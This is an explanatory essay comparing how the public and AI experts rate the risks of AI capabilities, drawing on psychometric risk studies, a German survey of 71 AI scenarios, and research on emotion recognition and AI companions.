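# Which AI capabilities the public finds threatening, and how well that matches expert assessments of risk

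## How the public and experts judge risk, and how to compare them

Survey research on public perception of AI risk studies how dangerous people think artificial intelligence is, and why some uses of it alarm them more than others. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys that came mostly from North America and Europe. It finds that opinion varies widely with the task an AI system performs, so a single figure for "fear of AI" leaves out important differences.

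Three kinds of AI capability differ enough to show the variation. The first is understanding people. For example, customer-service software classifies a caller as angry from their voice and passes the call to a manager. The second is acting independently. When someone asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser, to arrange a weekend away, it chooses the hotel and pays. The third is enhancing the body or merging with it. A healthy warehouse worker can lift more than they could unaided by wearing a powered frame that predicts their next movement. A more extreme example is an implant that joins a brain to a computer so that the two work as one.

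Researchers usually check whether people's fears match the danger by asking experts. Here, "the public" means people who answer a survey as ordinary citizens, and "experts" means people whom researchers chose for what they know about AI or its risks. Experts can include machine-learning engineers, lawyers who work on AI regulation and professional forecasters, who all know different things. Readers can therefore interpret a comparison only if they know who the experts were and what they assessed.

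### The psychometric study of risk

Psychologists compared lay and expert fears long before AI was a public concern. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and their husbands to rate thirty activities and technologies, from swimming and home appliances to handguns and nuclear power. This approach is called "psychometric" because it measures attitudes with numerical ratings.

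People who judged risk began by ordering the thirty items from least to most likely to kill. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. Next they decided whether each item's risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the item would have to become. Finally they rated every item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or years later, how well those exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how far skill or care can avert it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

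The answers to these nine questions overlap. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 US residents recruited through an online labor market. People tended to rate involuntary hazards as uncontrollable (the two ratings correlated at 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match) and new hazards as poorly understood by those exposed (0.86). Factor analysis, a statistical technique, reduces such overlapping ratings to a few underlying dimensions, and two were enough in both studies. The first is dread, the sense that a hazard is catastrophic, uncontrollable and imposed on people. The second is unfamiliarity, which goes with hazards that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. The makeup of these dimensions changed slightly between the studies. In 1978 involuntary risks were grouped with unfamiliar ones, while by 2013 a lack of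 choice and control contributed more to dread.

Nuclear power is the standard example. Car crashes kill and injure far more people every year, yet the 2013 respondents gave nuclear power an average risk rating of 64 and motor vehicles 50. Their answers on the nine scales may explain the difference. On the scale from killing people one at a time (1) to killing many at once (7), nuclear power averaged 5.97 and motor vehicles 4.10. On the scale from calm acceptance to gut dread, nuclear power averaged 5.28 and motor vehicles 2.56. Respondents also thought that skill and care protect a person from a car crash much better than from a reactor accident.

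The same research group also put the list of thirty to students, members of a local society called the Active Club and a panel of experts, and reported the results in *Rating the Risks*. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, but the club members ranked it eighth, so different groups within the public can judge the same risk differently. The experts thought nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did, and X-rays, surgery and swimming more risky.

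To explain these rankings, the researchers collected technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat "risk" as little more than the number of people an activity kills in a year. The League members' and students' ratings followed the estimates only moderately. Their ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from a combination of dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and the number of deaths they themselves expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine traits.

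Some evidence suggests this is lay error, and some suggests the public has a wider idea of risk. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any one year. The respondents' estimates look like error, although the official figure counts only prompt deaths. But someone who knew the death tolls could still object more to a danger that strikes a whole town at once, without its consent, than to one that drivers accept every day. *Perception of risk* (1987), a later summary of the field, warned that well-meant policies may be ineffective if policymakers do not understand how people respond to hazards. How far policy should follow lay judgment is a separate dispute.

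Researchers have since applied the method to gene technology, climate change and now AI. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare the views of the German public with those of AI researchers. The theory gives some reason to expect that people will fear some AI capabilities more than others. An AI agent that spends money without asking is novel and takes control away from the user, so it should score higher on both dimensions. An implant is at least as novel, but people normally choose to have one, and choice tends to lower dread.

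### Experts have leanings too

Surveys of toxicologists complicate the early picture of a public that judges risk by feeling and experts who judge it by calculation. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, compared the answers of 150 Canadian toxicologists surveyed in 1993 with those of 1,506 members of the Canadian public. The public was more likely to say "high risk" on 36 of 38 items, from street drugs to tap water. But the toxicologists' technical judgments also varied with their employer, gender and general outlook on society. Female toxicologists rated hazards as moderate or high more often than their male colleagues did, especially asbestos and breast implants. An earlier American survey had found that toxicologists in industry considered chemicals less harmful than toxicologists in universities and government did. These differences don't show who was right,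 because an industry toxicologist may know a compound better than anyone else but may also have reasons to view it favorably.

The makeup of the expert panel can also distort the comparison with the public. More than three quarters of the Canadian toxicologists who replied were men, so some of the gap between experts and the public may be a gap between men and women. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic traits that also affect judgments of risk.

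Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, found only one earlier test of whether experts judge risk more accurately than lay people. Its 15 experts, drawn from mixed fields, came closer to the true yearly death figures than the lay samples did. Wright and his co-authors then tested insurance underwriters, whose job is pricing risk, and university students, and afterwards doubted that experts are better at judging the size of a risk. That doubt is a reason to treat expert ratings of AI as informed testimony and to look for firmer evidence where it exists.

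### Threats to safety and threats to identity

The 1978 questionnaire was about the risk of dying, but much of the unease about AI has little to do with death. Social psychologists distinguish realistic threats, which are perceived dangers to safety, jobs or resources, from symbolic threats, which are perceived dangers to human identity, uniqueness or values. They first used this distinction to explain hostility between groups of people. For example, residents may resent newcomers because they compete for work, or because they seem to change the community's identity or values.

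Realistic threat depends on what a system could do to a person or a livelihood, while symbolic threat depends on what people had thought only humans could do, so a capability can provoke one without the other. A robot that packs boxes may cost a packer her wages, but few people feel less human because a machine can pack. Software that writes a moving condolence letter endangers nobody, but it can disturb a reader who believed that consolation had to come from someone who has grieved. Merging a brain with a machine could plausibly provoke both threats in the same person, who might worry about surgery and hacking and also about what it is to be a person.

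Evidence is more useful for resolving disagreements about facts than disagreements about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. On human extinction and jobs, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what. Values and definitions mattered more in disagreements about AI's effect on human relationships. For example, the paper compared Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman did not contest Kuyda's figures on reduced loneliness, but he questioned whether relief from an artificial partner counts as the benefit they were meant to measure. More data on loneliness would do little to change his mind. Podcast guests do not represent the public, but survey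 respondents can differ in the same two ways.

### Three yardsticks that go by the name of expert assessment

The phrase "expert assessment" can refer to ratings, to forecasts or to measured records of harm. They support different conclusions.

Ratings are the most common way to measure how people judge risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They could read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. "Dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, averaged 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5. "Competitive dynamics", the danger that rival developers race and release unsafe systems, had the same average. Ratings like these show which risks informed people take most seriously, but not whether their judgments are correct.

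The same experts also estimated a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe within five years, and a 16.6 percent chance for competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues caution that these percentages summarize belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, among other things, so two experts who gave the same percentage may have pictured very different events.

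A proper forecast names an event and a deadline, so people can check it afterwards. If a forecaster gives many events a 20 percent chance, about a fifth of them should happen. Forecasts are therefore the better standard for questions that resolve within a few years, but they help much less with the largest fears. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3 percent. Nobody can fully score that forecast before the century ends, or at all if extinction happens. Its credibility therefore depends on how well the same people forecast other questions.

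Measured records count past events such as deaths, crashes and data thefts. They are the only one of the three yardsticks that does not consist of opinion, but their quality varies a great deal. Among the thirty hazards in *Rating the Risks*, commercial aviation and handguns had counts of known victims, power plants had figures based on uncertain inference, and food coloring had no estimate at all. Because records cover only the past, decades without a disaster are weak evidence about an event that experts expect once in a thousand years, and there is almost no data yet on a device that only a handful of people use.

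All three yardsticks suit realistic threats, but they don't help us judge whether a machine that comforts the bereaved takes something away from human beings. Crash statistics are irrelevant to that question, and AI researchers have no special expertise in answering it.

### Agreement in level and agreement in order

The public and experts can agree in level, giving each risk about the same score, or in order, ranking the risks in about the same sequence whatever the scores. These two kinds of agreement can differ widely, as in an invented example where both groups rate four risks from 1 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk).

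| Invented risk | Public | Experts | Gap | Rank in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brain implant fails | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| A driverless car injures a pedestrian | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| An AI agent makes a payment nobody wanted | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A chatbot leaks private messages | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The average gap is (1 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 2 points, a large disagreement in level on a ten-point scale. The order is identical. To put a number on that, take the difference *d* between the two ranks of each risk, square it, and add up the squares. For *n* risks the rank correlation is

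ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

Every *d* here is zero, so ρ = 1, the highest possible value. If the experts swapped their top two scores, giving the car 8 and the implant 6, the average gap would still be 2 points, but two of the ranks would differ by one place and ρ would fall to 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If the experts reversed their scores completely, the public's average would still be 2 points above theirs, and ρ would be −1. An average gap therefore doesn't show whether the two groups have the same priorities. The rank correlation, in turn, ignores the size of the differences between scores, so a lead of a tenth of a point and a lead of five points both count as one place.

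Fox-Glassman and Weber compared their risk ratings with those from 1978. The highest average rating had dropped from 250 to 77, but the rank correlation between the two lists was 0.83, so people put the hazards in much the same order while using far smaller numbers. Part of the drop may reflect lower actual risk, since smoking had become less common and the rate of gun deaths had fallen. Part may come from comparing a civic group in Oregon with online workers across the country, or from how people use a scale with no upper limit. Rankings seem to be more reliable than the ratings themselves. Wright and colleagues found that underwriters and students had trouble estimating the likelihood of lethal events, but both groups ranked them quite well.

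If the public and experts rank dangers in the same order, they can agree on which to deal with first, even if they disagree about how much to spend on it. But people who rate a risk as high don't necessarily want it reduced. In 1978, the hazards that people rated riskiest were mostly the ones they most wanted made safer. In 2013, that link had almost disappeared. Handguns had the highest risk rating of the thirty hazards, yet respondents on average judged their current level of risk to be about acceptable.

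## Seventy-one AI scenarios rated by the German public and by AI researchers

Philipp Brauner and four colleagues at RWTH Aachen University asked ordinary Germans and academic AI researchers to judge the same 71 statements about what AI will do in the next ten years. The study first circulated in 2024 as *Misalignments in AI Perception*, and the journal *AI & Society* published the final version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, in April 2026. The statements include AI knowing people's secrets, flying aircraft and becoming part of the human body, so the study compares all three kinds of capability on the same scales.

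### How the survey worked

To cover the whole of society and not just the best-known uses of AI, the researchers started from sociological accounts that divide society into subsystems such as the economy, law, science, politics, religion and education (Petrova, 2026, *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*). Each scenario completed the phrase "In 10 years, AI ...", with endings that ranged from "is humorous" and "teaches students" to "destroys humanity".

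Each participant rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, chosen at random, on how likely, risky and beneficial they were, and on how positive or negative they were overall, which the study calls value. Each rating had six answer options, which the researchers converted to scores of -100, -60, -20, 20, 60 and 100. The paper prints the average scores with percent signs, but they are not percentages. An average likelihood score of 25 means that participants leaned slightly towards "likely", not that they saw a 25 percent chance.

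A panel company recruited 1,354 people for the public sample, matching the German population in age, gender, socio-economic status and federal state. The researchers removed 254 who did not finish, failed an attention check or rushed, leaving 1,100. The published article's abstract gives 1,110. The median participant finished in 9.8 minutes, less than ten seconds for each of the sixty ratings once the other questions are counted, so the scores reflect first reactions rather than considered forecasts.

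The experts were a convenience sample. The researchers wrote to about 450 people from their own professional networks and from the address lists of journals and conferences, and asked them to pass the survey on. After similar checks, 119 respondents remained, of whom 77 were from Germany and 10 from the Netherlands. All had more than a year of experience with AI, but half had five years or less. Forty-eight called themselves experts and 9 a "recognized authority", while 51 said they were well informed and 11 claimed only basic knowledge. "Expert" in this study therefore means an academic who works on AI, often a fairly junior one. The experts also rated AI in courtrooms, farming and care for the elderly, which an AI researcher may know little about.

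Of the 119 experts, 93 were men, while the public sample had slightly more women than men. The experts were also younger, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51 for the public. The main comparison did not adjust for gender or age. As with the Canadian toxicologists, the higher proportion of men among the experts may explain part of the gap between the two groups' ratings.

### The public sees more risk but ranks the scenarios similarly

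Averaged over all the scenarios, the experts expected more of AI, saw less risk and more benefit in it, and judged it less negatively.

| Average rating, from -100 to +100 | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | -5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | -19.7 | -4.0 |

Both groups thought the average scenario more risky than not, and the 15-point difference between them is less than half of one answer step. Individual risk ratings had a standard deviation of 56 points among the public and 63 among the experts, so the effect size is small (about *d* = 0.27). The public thought the average scenario slightly useless, while the experts thought it slightly useful.

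These averages depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, since a list with more medical uses and fewer wars would have made the public look less worried. They may also depend on the country. In PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, an article about a companion study of the German public, Brauner considers whether "German Angst" or the choice of topics explains the result. For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) put the same 71 statements to 52 people in Germany and 60 in China, and the Chinese respondents were more optimistic. The samples are too small to represent either country, but the difference is a reason not to assume that the German level of concern is universal. The main survey also dates from early 2023, just after the first wave of news about chatbots, and Petrova notes that opinions may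 have changed since.

Across the 71 scenarios, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for overall value. The paper doesn't report a correlation for risk, but the averages in its item table give 0.80, and the rank correlation is the same. The real agreement is probably a little closer, because only about 25 experts rated each scenario and random variation in their averages lowers the correlation.

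The public and the experts both rated misuse by criminals as the greatest risk, AI that determines warfare as the third greatest, and a humorous AI as the smallest. Five scenarios appear in both top tens: criminal misuse, warfare, AI that supervises private life, AI that "knows everything about me" and AI that controls which messages people receive. The public's other five were AI that administers justice, makes political decisions, decides on hiring and firing, escapes human control, or makes independent decisions that affect people's lives. The experts' other five were AI that writes news, favors certain groups of people, watches behavior in public, recreates itself, or divides society. The lists differ partly because they stop at ten, as the experts ranked hiring, politics and independent decisions 12th to 14th.

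The experts' averages are also more spread out. Their risk scores ranged from -60 to 78, and the public's from -23 to 68. The standard deviation across the scenarios was 31 for the experts and 19 for the public. Averages of 25 people vary more by chance than averages of more than 200, but the experts' standard deviation is still about 28 after removing that extra variation. The researchers suggest that experts judge AI with more nuance. The public's narrower range could also come from some people answering quickly and rating everything similarly, which would pull all 71 averages closer together.

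### Where the gaps are too large to be chance

Many of the differences on single scenarios could be accidents of who happened to rate them. If 119 experts each rate 15 of 71 scenarios, each scenario gets about 119 × 15 / 71 = 25 expert ratings. The same calculation gives about 232 ratings from the public. With the standard deviations above, the standard error of the gap on one scenario is roughly

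√(63²/25 + 56²/232) ≈ 13 points.

The usual 95 percent margin is about twice that, or 25 points. A smaller gap on a single scenario may be noise. Even if the two groups agreed perfectly, the gap would probably exceed the margin by chance on three or four of the 71 scenarios.

In fact 23 scenarios exceed it, and the public saw more risk in all of them. The experts gave the higher risk score on 17 scenarios, but never by more than 24 points, so none of these reversals is reliable on its own. Many of the 17 concern surveillance, the control of information, or unfair treatment, such as AI that watches people in public, writes the news, serves an elite, or prefers certain groups. Experts might know more about such uses because some already exist, but the survey did not ask people to explain their ratings.

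The largest gaps between the public's and the experts' risk scores are for things that most people would welcome. The public gave AI that "helps us to have better relationships" a risk score of 32.5, and the experts gave it -31.4. The scores were 11.3 and -50.8 for AI that "explains its decisions", and 29.0 and -21.3 for AI that "creates many jobs". Fifteen of the 71 statements name an outcome that sounds good in itself, such as better health, more wealth or a more sustainable society. The public's risk scores averaged 27 points above the experts' on those fifteen and 12 points above on the other 56.

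It is hard to see the danger in an AI that really does create jobs, but the likelihood ratings offer one explanation for the perceived risk. The public thought AI was unlikely to bring better relationships (-46.3) or many new jobs (-30.5), while the experts were neutral on the first (0.0) and leaned slightly towards the second (16.0). Some respondents may have been rating the risk of trusting such a promise, and others may have answered from a general unease about AI. Either way, a good part of the gap in perceived risk is about whether AI will deliver benefits, and safety measures alone would not close that part.

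### What a risk score measures

Risk depends on how bad an event would be and how likely it is, but respondents gave a single risk score for both. Nothing on the list could be more severe than "destroys humanity", yet the experts gave it a risk score of only 30.7, about half the 62.3 they gave "prefers certain groups of people". Likelihood evidently affected these scores, because the experts rated the destruction of humanity as worse than favoritism (a value of -80.8 against -59.4) but far less likely (-76.0 against 66.7).

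Across all 71 scenarios, ratings of likelihood and risk were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.04 among the experts and 0.15 among the public. The list includes many scenarios that people considered both likely and harmless, such as AI helpers, and these can hide a link between likelihood and risk among the harmful scenarios.

The public rated the same item, the destruction of humanity, at -43.4 for overall value, about the same as AI that decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal (-45.5). The experts rated these two scenarios 59 points apart. Few Germans can really think the two are equally bad. More likely, some respondents dismissed the statement about humanity's destruction as science fiction or marked a middling answer and moved on. The public's ratings are therefore least trustworthy for the most extreme scenarios, where a literal reading would make people seem oddly unconcerned.

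One of the most discussed fears is that AI "can no longer be controlled by humans", and the public and the experts disagreed more clearly about its likelihood than its risk. The public rated its risk at 57.2 and the experts at 43.9, a gap that could be noise. For likelihood, the public's score was 18.1 and the experts' was -24.2. That 42-point gap is well outside the margin of error, which is about 28 points for likelihood because those ratings vary more. Both groups considered loss of control a serious risk, but only the public leaned towards expecting it within ten years.

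### How each group weighs risk against benefit

Brauner and his co-authors also used regression to estimate how the overall value ratings change with risk when benefit stays the same, and with benefit when risk stays the same. Their main analysis averaged each participant's ratings on each dimension and compared participants with one another.

Among members of the public who gave equal benefit scores, those whose risk score was 10 points higher tended to give a value score 3.6 points lower. At equal risk, a benefit score 10 points higher went with a value score 7.0 points higher. Among experts, the corresponding figures were 2.0 and 6.2. Benefit therefore counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts. The published abstract contrasts experts, whose judgments follow benefits, with a public that puts more weight on risks. The public did give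 risks more weight than the experts did, but both groups gave benefits more weight than risks.

Petrova concludes from this that expected risk "barely moved the needle" for experts. A second analysis, in the paper's appendix, compared the 71 scenarios with one another instead of comparing people, and it points to a narrower conclusion.

| Change in overall value for 10 more points of | Public | Experts |
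|---|---|---|
| Risk, comparing people | -3.6 | -2.0 |
| Benefit, comparing people | +7.0 | +6.2 |
| Risk, comparing scenarios | -5.0 | -4.8 |
| Benefit, comparing scenarios | +7.1 | +8.0 |

When experts as a group considered one scenario riskier than another, they also judged it more negatively, by almost exactly as much as the public did. The two groups differ in how much weight they give risk only in comparisons between individuals. Members of the public who see more danger in AI than others do are usually much more negative about it, while experts who see more danger than their colleagues are not. The comparison between scenarios is more relevant to a government deciding which uses of AI to restrict.

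Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit in it (a correlation of -0.64). The link was weaker among experts (-0.30). This could reflect the affect heuristic, the tendency to let one overall feeling determine both judgments. Scenarios rated as riskier also tended to be rated as less beneficial, and this correlation was almost identical for the public (-0.52) and the experts (-0.53). The affect heuristic could explain that too, but so could the choice of scenarios, since some, such as "is misused by criminals", describe something both dangerous and useless.

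Because of the difference in weights, the researchers warn that experts who design AI according to their own view of the trade-off may produce what the paper calls "procrustean AI", after Procrustes, who in Greek myth stretched or cut his guests to fit the bed. People would have to adapt to the technology instead of the other way round. The researchers acknowledge in the abstract that they did not examine any AI systems or how anyone designs them. The equal weights in the scenario comparison make the worry less pressing where risk is concerned. The experts' much higher estimates of benefit are a better reason to worry, because a designer who is sure that a product helps people has less reason to consult them.

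### Understanding people, acting alone and merging with the body

Fifteen of the statements fit one of the three kinds of capability fairly well, though Brauner and his co-authors did not sort them that way. The table gives the risk ratings. A positive gap means that the public saw more risk.

| Kind | "In 10 years, AI ..." | Public | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | supervises our private life | 67.1 | 64.7 | 2.4 |
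| Understanding | knows everything about me | 60.8 | 74.4 | -13.6 |
| Understanding | knows my secrets | 46.0 | 41.7 | 4.3 |
| Understanding | supervises our behavior in public | 45.8 | 61.5 | -15.7 |
| Understanding | can recognize, understand and empathize with emotions | 29.1 | -1.0 | 30.1 |
| Understanding | *average of five* | 49.8 | 48.3 | 1.5 |
| Acting alone | determines warfare | 66.4 | 72.0 | -5.6 |
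| Acting alone | administers justice | 64.6 | 39.5 | 25.1 |
| Acting alone | makes political decisions | 62.8 | 54.7 | 8.1 |
| Acting alone | can no longer be controlled by humans | 57.2 | 43.9 | 13.3 |
| Acting alone | makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 52.8 | 50.0 | 2.8 |
| Acting alone | decides on medical treatments | 45.9 | 12.8 | 33.1 |
| Acting alone | takes off, flies and lands airplanes | 37.0 | -13.0 | 50.0 |
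| Acting alone | drives automobiles | 36.1 | -11.1 | 47.2 |
| Acting alone | *average of eight* | 52.9 | 31.1 | 21.8 |
| Merging | becomes part of the human body | 48.8 | 26.4 | 22.4 |
| Merging | controls hybrids of humans and technology | 40.9 | 27.3 | 13.6 |
| Merging | *average of two* | 44.9 | 26.9 | 18.0 |

The public rated the three kinds about the same, with averages of 50, 53 and 45. The largest difference, 8 points, is a fifth of an answer step. The experts averaged 48, 31 and 27. They were about as worried as the public by AI that knows or understands people, but much less worried by AI that acts alone or merges with the body.

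An average over several scenarios is based on more ratings than a single score, so its margin of error is smaller. The 22-point gap on acting alone is well above its margin of about 9. The 18-point gap on merging is no larger than its margin, which is wide because there are only about 50 expert ratings. The experts' own ratings of understanding and acting alone differ by 17 points, just above the margin of 14. All these margins are slightly too narrow because they treat several ratings by the same person as if they came from different people.

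The experts may have given merging a low risk score because they did not expect it. Their average likelihood ratings were 45 for the five understanding scenarios, 28 for the eight on acting alone and 1 for the two on merging, the same order as their risk scores. But likelihood alone does not explain the ranking, because the experts also disliked the understanding scenarios much more than the other two kinds. Their value ratings were -44 for understanding, -1 for acting alone and 5 for merging. A low likelihood rating did not stop them from giving a low value rating, since they rated extinction as very unlikely and still terrible. The public's value ratings were negative for all three kinds, at -36, -30 and -23 respectively.

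#### Acting alone, or having power over people

The choice of scenarios could distort these results. Adding five more to the group on acting alone (AI that decides about our death, decides on hiring and dismissals, grants loans, runs companies or conducts diplomacy) hardly changes the averages, which become 52 for the public and 31 for the experts. But removing cars and planes from the original eight raises the experts' average from 31 to 45, close to their score for understanding people, and the public's to 58. The experts' low average for AI that acts alone therefore mostly reflects their lack of worry about machines that do technical jobs.

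An exploratory analysis by the researchers suggests a better dividing line, between supportive and dominant systems. Petrova reports that grouping the 71 scenarios by participants' ratings produced these two main clusters. The public and AI researchers both mostly viewed supportive systems favorably, such as AI that monitors health or helps to plan a city. Dominant systems make political decisions or determine warfare. Both groups recognized the division, but the public was quicker to treat the autonomous scenarios as one severe threat. Because the analysis looked for patterns after the data were collected, a new sample could divide differently.

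The item ratings fit this division well. The public gave a risk score of 14.3 to AI that determines the construction and infrastructure of cities and 19.9 to AI that controls food production, though both systems would act on a large scale with a great deal of independence. AI that administers justice got 64.6, and AI that decides on hiring and dismissals got 58.0. The experts made the same distinction, giving -5.8 to cities and 1.5 to food, but 39.5 to justice and 56.3 to hiring. Both groups seem more alarmed by AI that has authority over individuals, such as the power to convict them or end their employment, than by AI that works without supervision.

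The two groups disagree about the risk of using AI for skilled tasks in which a mistake can kill someone. The public's risk scores for planes, cars and medical treatment were between 36 and 46, and the experts' were between -13 and 13. All three gaps are outside the margin of error. Dread may play a part, since an airline passenger cannot take the controls. The public still expected self-driving cars to arrive, giving them a likelihood of 68.9, which was higher than the experts' 60.2 and higher than the public's score for any other scenario. Unlike most disagreements in the survey, the one about the risk of these tasks can be partly checked against accident records.

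#### Two scenarios on merging

The evidence on merging is the thinnest of the three. One of its two scenarios, AI that "controls hybrids of humans and technology", is also partly about AI in control, so a respondent could dislike it without objecting to implants. The other, AI that "becomes part of the human body", tests attitudes to merging more directly. The two groups' risk ratings for it differ by 22 points, just inside the margin of error for one scenario. They differed more on its benefit, which the experts scored at 41.7 and the public at 0.9. Many experts seem to have been thinking of a useful application, perhaps a medical device, that the public was not. The wording left open whether the technology would treat a patient or enhance a healthy person.

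#### Knowing about people and understanding their feelings

The near-perfect agreement on understanding people comes from averaging two different kinds of scenario. Four of the five scenarios are about information, with AI watching people, knowing their secrets or knowing everything about them. The average risk score for these four is 61 among experts and 55 among the public. Experts ranked "knows everything about me" second for risk among all 71 scenarios, and the public ranked it sixth. The experts' higher score on it is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that they find this fear exaggerated.

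The fifth scenario is AI that can recognize, understand and empathize with emotions. The public gave it a risk score of 29.1, while the experts gave it a neutral -1.0. The public judged it negatively overall (-14.8) and the experts positively (13.1), although both groups thought it about as likely as not to happen. The public's risk score was below its average for the whole list, and Germans in 2023 were far less worried about this scenario than about an AI that knew their secrets.

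## AI that reads emotions, knows secrets and keeps people company

Reading someone's emotions and knowing their secrets depend on different technology. An AI can infer what someone is feeling from their face, voice or words, and it can work out facts about them from the records they leave behind. It can also talk with them for months, as a friend would.

### How the three technologies work

To build emotion recognition software, a developer collects photographs or recordings, pays people to label each one with an emotion, and trains a model to predict the labels. Given a new face, the model scores each emotion on its list based on features such as lowered brows. Voice systems use pitch, loudness and speed, and text systems use the words. All of them learn to predict the emotion an onlooker would name, which may not be the one the person feels.

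Software can use data about people to infer secrets they never wrote down, and it doesn't need images or recordings of them. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, trained a model on the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, it identified which was which 88 percent of the time. Fewer than 5 percent of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model mostly relied on Likes with no obvious connection to sexuality.

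A companion is usually a language model with a persona and often a memory of earlier conversations. Developers can adjust how warm it is. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking, then added or subtracted it in measured doses. Adding a full dose made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences of its own, and express personal interest in the user, while subtracting a full dose made it cold and formal. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

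### What people accept from employers, police and chatbots

In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults, reported in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), seven in ten opposed employers using face recognition to analyze employees' expressions. Americans were more open to police using face recognition to identify people. In Pew's November 2021 survey of 10,260 adults, 46 percent said widespread police use would be good for society, 27 percent said it would be bad and the rest were unsure.

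*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found people more skeptical of AI where it seems to threaten civil liberties, as in surveillance, and more supportive where it seems to extend human abilities, as in medical diagnosis. The Pew results don't quite fit this pattern. The review also found that trust in the institution using the AI matters, which may be why the police got more support than employers. The two Pew questions differ in who is watching, what they look for and who benefits, so comparing them can't show how much of the opposition is to emotion reading itself. Both surveys are also several years old.

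Concern about personal data is at least as widespread. For *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), Pew surveyed 5,101 adults in May of that year. Among those who had heard of AI, 81 percent expected companies that use it to use personal information in ways that would make people uncomfortable, but 62 percent also expected the information to be used in ways that make people's lives easier.

Even so, many people tell chatbots a great deal. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, as 27 percent of US adults do. Of these users, 39 percent had told an AI things they would not tell other people, and the same share agreed that AI "understands me better than most people". They chose to confide in a chatbot, so they may be less worried about privacy than other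 Americans. But Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned ordinary British adults to a chatbot, and they were also fairly comfortable sharing personal information with it, scoring 68 out of 100 on average. People may worry more about what a company might do with their secrets than about telling them to a chatbot.

In 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33 percent had used AI as a companion, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 82 percent had used it to look things up. Almost half of those in Australia with an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 percent of those in Poland. In most countries, medium was the most common rating.

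Those figures are about use, and people can use a technology they think is bad for society. In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 US adults how AI would affect people's ability to form meaningful relationships. Half said AI would worsen that ability, and 5 percent said AI would improve it. Opinion varies a lot between countries. The Daily Tribune's *Survey finds generational split over AI companions* describes a YouGov poll in which 50 percent of Indonesians, but only 24 percent of Japanese, said AI companions could improve personal connection and wellbeing.

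### Machines that feel too much, or too little

Psychologists have two explanations for why such systems make people uneasy, and the two seem to conflict. One is that people find it disturbing when machines seem to have feelings or to understand the feelings of others. The other is that people fear machines that lack human qualities a job requires.

The first explanation came from the "uncanny valley", the idea that a robot becomes creepy when it looks almost human. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) suspected that such robots are creepy because people imagine a mind behind the face. They showed 120 people a video of a robot's head, either from the front, showing its humanlike face, or from behind, showing its wiring. Those who saw the face felt more uneasy and thought the robot was more capable of feeling.

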